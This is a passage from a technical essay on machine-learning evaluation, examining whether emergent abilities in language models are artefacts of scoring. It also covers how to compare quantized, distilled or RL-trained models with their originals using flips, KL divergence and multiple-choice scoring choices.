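Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance. Since only the score changed, this is good evidence that the score caused the apparent jump on these tasks. When they generated more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

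In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer et al. produced sudden jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted the images whose error was below a cutoff. For some cutoffs, this count stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the networks grew.

Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, is weaker evidence. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had annotated by hand appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice score. But if most tasks use those two scores, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. It would be better to compare the rate of jumps under each score on the same tasks.

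They also used a formula to look for jumps, which divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the typical step between neighbouring models:

emergence score = ± (max − min) / √(median of the squared steps)

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5, below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues required, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The score can also be misleadingly high, because the formula uses the order of the models by size but not the differences in size between them. A large gap in size can therefore produce a high score by itself.

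Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. Exact match can still be a good score under their argument. An arithmetic answer with four of five digits right is usually useless, so a user would experience the steep rise as real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise interprets the argument as a claim about whether the rise is predictable, not as advice to give up discontinuous scores.

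### Jumps under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether exact match caused the jump. They rescored three text-generation tasks with every measure BIG-Bench provides and found the jump under each one, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp too. In their simulations, both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU measures how often runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the output match a reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four rates. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, these rates are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, so BLEU is about p^2.5. At per-token accuracies of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, BLEU is therefore about 0.18, 0.57 and 0.88.

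BLEU is non-linear, but far less so than exact match on ten tokens, and a model that gets half its tokens right should already score well above zero. BLEU does have a cutoff for short answers, because it is zero unless a run of four tokens matches. The reply weakens Wei and colleagues' evidence but doesn't refute it, and it doesn't cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the right answer for six tasks. In all six, the loss fell steadily among the smaller models, even though their scores were no better than chance. This supports the view that the usual scores hide gradual progress. On the three text-generation tasks, however, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the model size where the score jumped, and the loss fell at a different rate after it. A steep scoring formula could make the score jump while the loss fell smoothly,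 but it would not produce an elbow in the loss.

In the three multiple-choice tasks, as the smaller models increased in size, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones. The two losses separated only at a certain size, where accuracy also rose substantially. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which removed the very large losses from both averages. The smooth fall in loss therefore did not reflect progress in telling right answers from wrong ones.

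### When a better Brier score is no better than guessing

The Brier score is a common graded alternative to accuracy. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The table applies it to five invented models answering four-option questions. "Arbitrary" means that the model's top option is right a quarter of the time.

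| Probabilities | Accuracy | Mean probability of the right option | Loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on an arbitrary option, 0.01 on the others | 25% | 0.25 | 3.46 | 1.44 |
| 0.70 on an arbitrary option, 0.10 on the others | 25% | 0.25 | 1.82 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 on every option | 25% | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.28 on the right option, 0.24 on the others | 100% | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 on the right option, 0.10 on the others | 100% | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

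Accuracy quadruples from the third row to the fourth while the probabilities barely change, which is the kind of jump that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. The Brier score and the loss both improve greatly from the first row to the third, but only because the model's guesses become less confident. The model has no information about the answers in any of these rows.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this point about the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, where they tested whether jumps still appear with graded scores. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and repeatedly tested them on 12 datasets during training. They plotted performance against pre-training loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

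Performance improved from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were the exam questions in MMLU (English) and C-Eval (Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability began to rise at the same point as accuracy. The Brier score was already falling before then, but it had not dropped below 0.75, the value for uniform guessing.

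The result for the probability of the right option is the stronger evidence, because that measure has no cutoff and, as the table shows, a guessing model can't raise its average by becoming less confident. A guessing model can lower its Brier score that way, so a smoothly falling Brier score isn't enough to show that a jump was a mirage. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, but interpreting that result requires knowing whether the early improvement brought the score below the value for uniform guessing.

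Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a jump. They write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. This still contradicts the claim that graded measures improve smoothly from the beginning, and anyone who extrapolated from the flat part would have missed the climb. But it does not show that the models learned the material all at once. They may, for example, have first had to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

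### Which graded score?

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) object that token edit distance can be a poor measure of the ability being tested. They tested 56 models on a word-unscrambling task. Exact match was flat and then rose sharply, while token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. Token edit distance also correlated poorly with exact match and hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

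A model can easily earn partial credit for unscrambling words without any skill. If the scrambled word is "lisetn" and the model copies it, four of the six letters are in the right place for "listen". Wei and colleagues had left word unscrambling out of their comparison of partial-credit scores for this reason. The objection is weaker for the arithmetic tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues used, since getting more digits right usually reflects better arithmetic. Wu and Lo tested only word unscrambling.

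For multiple-choice questions, they use a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the right option:

score = −(1 − p)²

Here p is the probability of the right option after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one, and higher scores are better. Whether the jump survives depends on the dataset and on the rescaling:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Score with rescaling | Score without rescaling |
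|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | jump | jump | jump |
| Arithmetic | jump | jump | smooth |
| Persian question answering | jump | smooth | smooth |

Without rescaling, the score also rises when the model moves probability from irrelevant tokens to the answer options. This can happen gradually and is little indication of which option the model prefers. Wu and Lo found that the rescaled score tracked accuracy more closely on all three datasets. A smooth curve without rescaling is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress in arithmetic. But the rescaled score has the same weakness as the ordinary Brier score. If a guessing model went from the first row of the table above to the third, its score would improve from −0.74 to −0.56.

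Wu and Lo attribute the flat part of the curve to two trends that cancel out. They sorted questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. As those models grew, performance on the easiest questions improved and then got worse, while performance on the hardest got worse and then improved. One of the hard questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't".

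If this is correct, the models were changing a great deal while the average was flat, and the improvement is partly predictable. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, and forecast the rise on MMLU, which a standard method missed. But part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Questions that small models happened to guess correctly count as easy, and performance on them would fall when other models guessed less luckily. Sorting the questions by the results of half the models and plotting the results of the other half would test this.

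### Clusters across random seeds

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On some tasks, most runs either succeeded or failed, with few in between.

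An invented example shows how this can create a jump. Successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean accuracy over many runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 51.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73.0% | 90% |

The chance of success and the mean both rise steadily. Someone who trained one model of each size would most likely see accuracies of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. The third model really would be able to do the task when the second couldn't, but the model size at which the jump appeared would be partly luck.

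Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on longer ones. They trained 200 models of each size. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs grew gradually. To rule out an effect of exact-match scoring, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token in the answer, averaged over the test problems. The runs still fell into two clusters.

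They also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued training it with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of loss across seeds also had more than one peak on the test answers (p < 0.001), but only one on the training text.

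This is good evidence that some jumps have causes other than a cutoff in the score. Log-loss could still compress a wide range of good runs into one cluster near zero, so log-odds would be a stricter test. The MMLU result also mostly reflects the answer format. Random guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores near 0% isn't producing valid answers, and many models in the better group had learned little more than to name an option.

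The results don't fully support either side of the dispute. The outcomes clustered even with a continuous score, which contradicts the idea that such scores make progress smooth. But some runs succeeded at model sizes much smaller than those at which most runs did, so the size at which a single curve jumps is not the minimum size needed for the ability. The ability did appear abruptly at that minimum, since no single-layer addition model managed the longer sums, however wide it was, while some three-layer models did very well.

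### Late jumps during training

Accuracy can also jump while a single model trains. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then rapidly learns to generalise. Again, the jump can come from the accuracy measure, as in a very simple model, or from a change in the network itself, as in a small transformer.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a "student" that learns to copy a "teacher", where both simply multiply the inputs by a list of weights. The student's prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε. The errors are normally distributed with a variance equal to the loss L, so the accuracy depends only on the loss:

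accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within a given distance of its mean. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the test loss is always 100 times the training loss:

| Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 68.3% | 0.1 | 8.0% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 24.8% |
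| 0.00001 | 100% | 0.001 | 68.3% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 0.0001 | 99.8% |

Both losses fell tenfold at every step, including the one where the test loss passed the cutoff ε. But in the third row the student seems to have memorised the training data without understanding it, and by the fifth row it seems to understand. A different ε would have changed when this apparent shift occurred.

The gap between the two losses is real. When there are few training examples, they hardly vary in some directions of the input space. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss, so the student corrects them slowly, but they count fully in the test loss. Let λ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When λ is below 1, the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is approximately

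delay = log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the learning rate. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the delay 83 times as long. The score therefore creates the appearance of a transition, but the slower progress on new data would be visible in the loss as well. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also found grokking in linear models, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves.

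A cutoff in the accuracy score doesn't explain all grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs, and the model soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. The loss on those pairs, which has no cutoff, also stayed high and then dropped sharply.

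They worked out how the trained network does the sum. It represents the numbers a and b as angles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a logit that is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, which they call key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always have a cosine of 0.998, almost a tie. A wrong answer that comes close at one frequency is usually far off at the others, so adding them together gives the right answer a clear lead.

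From this they defined two progress measures, graded quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies, so it reflects how well the general method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies, so it reflects how well the network does without that method. Both changed gradually before test accuracy jumped.

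Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the general method alongside the memorised answers. In the last phase, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorised answers, and accuracy jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other mathematical operations, explains that noise from the memorised answers severely hampers the general method until they are removed.

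So the network's behaviour on new pairs changes quickly, but the mechanism behind it grows slowly. The evidence for the mechanism is strong, because removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. However, Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies by studying the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures this way, then apply them to earlier stages of training. Because such a measure depends on knowing the final mechanism, researchers can use it to explain a jump but not to predict one.

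### Telling a jump in the score from a jump in the model

Researchers can estimate very low exact-match scores without adding questions or assuming that errors on different tokens are independent. The probability that a model samples the whole right answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the right tokens before it. The average of this probability over all the questions is the expected exact-match score, even when that score is one in a billion. If the logarithm of this average rises steadily across the smaller models and the same trend predicts the larger ones, the jump comes from the choice of score. A bend at the model size where exact match starts to rise sharply would point to a change in how the models improve.

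For multiple-choice questions, the most useful quantity is the right option's margin over the highest-scoring wrong option on each question. The loss and the Brier score can both improve through lower confidence alone, but a model that is only guessing can't increase the share of questions with a positive margin. If the whole distribution of margins shifts steadily upwards, a rise in accuracy as it passes zero is an effect of the cutoff. If the distribution stays still and then starts to move, or splits into two groups, the rise reflects a change in the model.

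Researchers need more models and more seeds to judge how sudden a jump is. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous changes during training under continuous internal measures, but measurements at a limited number of points can only show that a change was fast compared with the distance between them. Researchers can test this by adding model sizes or training stages in between. If the jump spreads out over the added points, the change was fast but gradual. Individual models do change abruptly if the jump stays within one interval, however short, and occurs at different points for different seeds, though an average over seeds would hide this.

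Experiments on a model's internals can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. If researchers can find the mechanism behind an ability, they can remove it from models before and after the jump. If removing it harms only the later models, the mechanism probably appeared at the jump. If the earlier models already contain a working version that something else suppresses, as in the modular addition network, the ability was developing before accuracy rose.

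## Comparing a model with its compressed or distilled copy

Researchers also compare a model with a copy that is supposed to behave like it, usually because the copy takes less memory or computation to run. Quantization makes a copy by storing the weights at lower precision. Language models typically use 16 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up about 35 gigabytes, but each stored number can have only 16 values. In a simple scheme, each block of 32 weights shares a scale. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.2. Mixed-precision schemes use more bits for sensitive parts, such as the attention layers, and fewer for the rest (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Accuracy is Not Enough*). Distillation instead trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one,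 the teacher.

A copy can match the original model in accuracy, in its top choices, or in its probabilities. Equal probabilities guarantee equal top choices, and equal top choices guarantee equal accuracy, but neither holds in reverse. Suppose the original gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong. A copy that gets the first wrong and the second right has the same accuracy, although both its answers differ from the original's. Another copy might have the same top choices as the original but give each a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so sampling from it would produce other answers half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

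### Same accuracy, different answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts how many answers flip between right and wrong when a model is compressed. The table below shows some of its results on MMLU, where each question has four options. Both columns of changes are in percentage points, and flips are a share of all questions.

| Chat model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Flips at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits | Flips at 4 bits |
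|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | −0.30 | 4.2% | −0.58 | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.5% | −0.10 | 3.4% | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 63.2% | −0.55 | 3.3% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| Yi-6B | 63.0% | 0.00 | 3.6% | −1.53 | 9.4% |
| Yi-34B | 74.9% | +0.05 | 2.5% | −1.71 | 7.1% |

The 8-bit method in the table rounds the activations as well as the weights. A method that rounded only the weights to 8 bits caused flips on just 0.3% to 1.4% of questions. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%. Flips were more common on GSM8K, where the model must write out its working and one changed token can affect everything after it. One Cohere model scored 69.5% both before and after 8-bit quantization, but the outcome changed on 12.4% of the problems.

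Gains and losses nearly balance, even though on four-option questions a right answer can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers change more easily because the model's top option leads by less. In Llama-2-70B, the average lead in probability was 0.76 when the top option was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, or about 3.2 losses and 4.9 changes to wrong answers per 100 questions. Their figures imply that half of those 4.9 changes landed on the right option, compared with a third if the model had chosen randomly among the other three, which gives about 2.4 gains against 3.2 losses.

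Across models and compression methods, KL and the MMLU flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.98. Both measures rank these copies in nearly the same order, but a method's improvement can look larger by one measure than by the other. Felicio tested models trained with simulated 4-bit rounding so that they could adapt to it. Their KL was 29% to 57% of the KL from ordinary quantization, while their flip rate was 55% to 77% of the ordinary rate, as the square-root relationship between flips and KL predicts.

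Perplexity, another common check, is the exponential of the average loss on real text. It depends only on the probability of each actual token, so increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others. Dutta and colleagues illustrated this by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 while KL rose to 5.67 and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61% to 22%.

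The unchanged perplexity is probably an artefact, because probabilities no longer sum to one after noise is added to their logarithms. Rescaling them adds log Z to the loss at each token, where Z is the sum of the noisy probabilities. Noise that is unrelated to the actual token averages out, so the mean loss rises by the mean of log Z, which is also the mean KL. At the lowest noise level, where KL was 0.20, perplexity should therefore have risen from 5.70 to about 7.0. Under real compression, gains and losses can still cancel and leave perplexity unchanged.

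Flips also don't show that a copy is worse. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks. Every quantized version of Llama-2-70B scored lower than the original. But among the six quantized versions of Llama-2-13B, the two with the most flips scored highest, at 6.86 and 6.81, compared with 6.52 for the original. Dutta and colleagues attribute such improvements to noise in the grading. That is plausible with so few tasks, but the same noise weakens the evidence that flips predict worse writing.

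A distributional measure can exaggerate the difference between two models if it includes outputs that are irrelevant to the task. Qamar and colleagues quantized Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, which asks which of two solutions to a practical problem is better. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, with flips on 4.8% of questions, but total variation was 0.56. They calculated total variation over every token that could follow the prompt, whereas accuracy compared the likelihoods of the two complete solutions. Much of the 0.56 could therefore come from tokens that begin neither solution. The difference between the models' answer probabilities could be much smaller, because grouping tokens into answers can lower total variation but not raise it.

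### Splitting a score change into volume and direction

The relationship between flips and accuracy follows from simple counting. Suppose a test has N items. Let g be the number of gains, which only the copy gets right, and l the number of losses, which only the original gets right. The copy's score differs from the original's by (g − l)/N. Nikolić and colleagues rewrite this using the volume V = g + l and the direction f = g/V, the share of flips that are gains. Since g = fV and l = (1 − f)V,

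change in score = V(2f − 1)/N

This is exact whenever the score is the share of items answered correctly. With 200 items:

| Gains | Losses | Volume | Direction | Flip rate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2% | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 0.50 | 12% | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 0.25 | 12% | −6 points |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0.00 | 6% | −6 points |

The second copy has the same score as the original, but 24 outcomes changed. A user who relied on any of the 12 lost items would notice. The third copy has the same flip rate as the second but is clearly worse. The fourth has the same drop in score as the third, with half as many flips.

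The formula also shows how much of a score difference could be due to chance. If each of the 24 flips is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √24, or 4.9 items, which is 2.4 points on this test. A copy that is no worse than the original could easily score 3 points lower. A split as uneven as 6 to 18 would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

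### Choosing between lightly compressed copies

Popular models often have dozens of public quantized versions. Running a full set of benchmarks on each takes a lot of compute, so people often compare them by their KL divergence from the original model. Nikolić and colleagues tested this practice on 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, with about 2 to 10 bits per weight. They measured KL on Wikipedia text and averaged each version's scores on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use, plus general knowledge for Devstral.

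The table gives rank correlations for all versions and for just those closest to the original (KL of at most 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral).

| Correlation between | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL and score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Top-1 agreement and score | +0.70 | −0.04 | +0.86 | +0.25 |
| KL and volume | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
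| KL and direction | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Across the full range of versions, both KL and top-1 agreement predict the score well, mostly because they identify the badly damaged ones. Among the versions closest to the original, neither predicts it usefully. The same was true of 12 other variants of the measurement, including median KL, perplexity, and the use of longer passages or text closer to the benchmark tasks. Replacing a threshold measure with a distributional one therefore doesn't help here.

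The last two rows show why. KL still tracks how many outcomes change, but it is only weakly related to whether the changes are gains or losses. When f is close to 0.5, 2f − 1 is close to zero, so even a large volume has little effect on the score. In heavily compressed versions, f falls as the volume grows, and both lower the score.

However, the correlation of 0.00 is weaker evidence than it appears. Nikolić and colleagues chose the KL cutoffs so that the correlation below them would not be statistically significant, which is partly circular. When they repeated the analysis with the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. But restricting the range of scores also weakens a correlation. The scores of the closest 17 Qwen versions run only from 0.707 to 0.731, and some of that spread must be luck of the kind calculated above, which no measure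 could predict.

The groups are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (−0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral), and a moderate correlation is still possible. All four authors work at ByteShape, which made 10 of the Qwen versions. Two of these are among the closest 17 and have the highest KL in that group, and one of the two has the best score of all 28. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.28. This is similar to the result for Devstral, whose closest 16 include no ByteShape versions, but neither is significant. Reliably detecting a correlation of −0.25 would take about 120 models.

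KL was no better at predicting results on individual prompts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Nikolić and colleagues calculated KL on the responses of five lightly compressed versions. The typical KL was only 8% to 22% higher on problems that a version failed than on those it passed. They also compared one ByteShape version with each of five others on problems that only one of the pair solved. The version with the lower KL solved the problem in 42% to 49% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that departing from the original's wording matters less in code because many different programs can solve the same problem.

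KL is useful for rejecting badly damaged copies, but choosing among the rest requires testing them on the task. KL or total variation is more useful when fidelity itself is the aim, as in speculative decoding. Felicio measured total variation on fixed text and used it to predict how many drafted tokens the larger model would accept when both models picked their most likely token. The average error was 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL had errors of 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code, because the relationship between KL and how often the models' top choices differ depends on the text.

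### Students that match their teacher's accuracy

A distilled student starts from different weights, so it has more room to differ from its teacher than a quantized copy does. In the standard method, the student minimises

−Σ P(v) log Q(v)

where P is the teacher's distribution and Q the student's, often with both at a raised temperature so that unlikely options count for more. This equals the KL from teacher to student plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't affect. A perfectly trained student would therefore copy every probability.

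In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found that students often fall well short of matching their teachers' predictions. They trained a small text classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, then distilled it into a student. The teacher's accuracy was 79.4% and the student's was 80.4%, but the two models agreed on only 86.5% of reviews, with a KL divergence of 0.124. With two labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so these figures imply that the student correctly labeled about 7.3% of reviews that the teacher got wrong, and mislabeled about 6.3% that the teacher got right.

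On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 77.2% of test images, with a KL divergence of 0.836. The student had enough capacity to copy the teacher exactly, but ordinary training evidently failed to find that solution. In a related experiment, even 5,000 passes through the training images raised agreement on those images to only 83%. But when Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement reached nearly 100%.

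Top-1 agreement between a model and its copy is hard to interpret because accurate models tend to agree anyway. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models, none trained on another's outputs, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. As a control, they distilled a second student from a different teacher and compared it with the first teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Much of the measured agreement therefore reflects general accuracy and is weak evidence of what the student learned from its particular teacher.

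A copy that matches the original more closely is not always more accurate. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teachers on one half. Students distilled on that same half were more accurate than students distilled on the other half, but matched the teacher less well by both top-1 agreement and KL. As in the quantization results, the two measures ranked the copies in the same order, but neither predicted which was more accurate. When they distilled groups of models into a single student, the closest student was not always the most accurate, but its probabilities always best matched how often it was right.

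Later results on whether fidelity helps accuracy are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between top-1 agreement and the benefit of distillation on small datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between teacher–student agreement and the student's performance.

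### When a few tokens carry most of the change

The same measures can compare a model before and after further training meant to improve it. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model writes many solutions and training favours those that reach the right answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, SimpleRL and DAPO, on competition mathematics problems.

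At each token, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the midpoint M of the two distributions P and Q and averages the KL from each to M:

JS = ½ KL(P to M) + ½ KL(Q to M)

Unlike KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. In the trained models' own solutions, it was close to zero at more than 98% of tokens for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, changed many more tokens.

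Meng and colleagues tested whether the few large changes mattered by letting the original model write solutions but taking the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a cutoff. They also did the reverse. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. "Changed tokens" excludes cases where both models would have written the same token.

| Main model | Tokens taken from | Share taken | Changed tokens per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
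|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

This result follows partly from the method. A mixture that uses the trained model wherever the two models noticeably differ is almost the trained model, so it should perform about as well. The more informative finding is that the tiny differences at all the other tokens have little combined effect on performance.

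Average KL hides this pattern, as it did for compressed models on GSM8K. Felicio measures how evenly KL is spread by dividing the mean of √KL over tokens by the square root of the mean KL. If a share s of tokens all have a KL of k and the rest have none, the ratio is

s√k / √(sk) = √s

so it is 1 when the change is even and 0.14 when 2% of tokens carry all of it. For compressed models, the typical ratio was 0.75 on ordinary prose and 0.38 on GSM8K. Those values would result if 56% and 14% of tokens carried all the divergence. Because flips grow roughly with √KL at each token, someone who assumed an even spread when only 2% of tokens had changed would overestimate the number of flips about sevenfold.

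Average top-1 agreement is no more informative. At tokens with a divergence above 0.1, about 30% of the trained models' top choices were already the original's top choice, so a count of changed top choices leaves out those tokens. Training changed only a few tokens in a hundred, so SimpleRL and the original probably have the same top choice at around 98% of tokens or more. Yet SimpleRL solves three times as many problems, because most of the resulting changes in outcome are gains. Quantization, by comparison, can change one answer in eight and leave accuracy the same.

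Reporting the share of tokens above a divergence cutoff, or the 95th and 99th percentiles, would show how concentrated the divergence is, which an average does not. It would not show which changes are useful. Meng and colleagues gave high-KL tokens more weight during training, which raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving low-KL tokens more weight raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment provides little evidence that training should target the tokens that change most.

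## Answer options, sampled answers and graders

The accuracy of a model or its compressed copy also depends on how the evaluator turns its output into an answer. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read what the model writes or compare the probabilities of the options. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tried four set-ups with the same model weights and MMLU questions. Three gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%, but the fourth gave 21.1%, which is no better than guessing. The fourth compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of a chat reply, where the model may not normally put a letter.

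### Four scores for one question

Suppose the right answer to a question is B, and two models give these probabilities to the first token of their reply:

| First token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| B (right) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0 |

With greedy decoding, Model 1 writes "The correct answer is B" and Model 2 writes "B". There are four common ways to score them:

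| Score | Definition | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 1 if the text gives the right option | 1 | 1 |
| Most likely letter | 1 if B is the most likely of the four letters | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of the right letter | P(B) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Renormalised probability | P(B) ÷ [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)] | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The models tie on the written answer. Model 2 is ahead on the next two scores, and Model 1 is ahead on the last, although its most likely letter is wrong. The plain probability penalises Model 1 for starting with "The". Renormalising removes this penalty, but the score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong letters. A softmax over the four letters gives the renormalised probabilities, and *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for MMLU.

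Evaluators can also score the text of each option instead of its letter, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer options tend to score lower, so *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens. This can change the top choice. An option with two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total of −1.39 and an average of −0.69. A one-token option with a probability of 0.4 scores −0.92 either way, so it is the top choice by total but not by average.

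Some benchmarks have to mix scoring methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by average log-probabilities and closed models by their written answers, because the closed models' probabilities are unavailable. Part of any gap between the two groups could therefore come from the difference in scoring.

### From log-probability to accuracy

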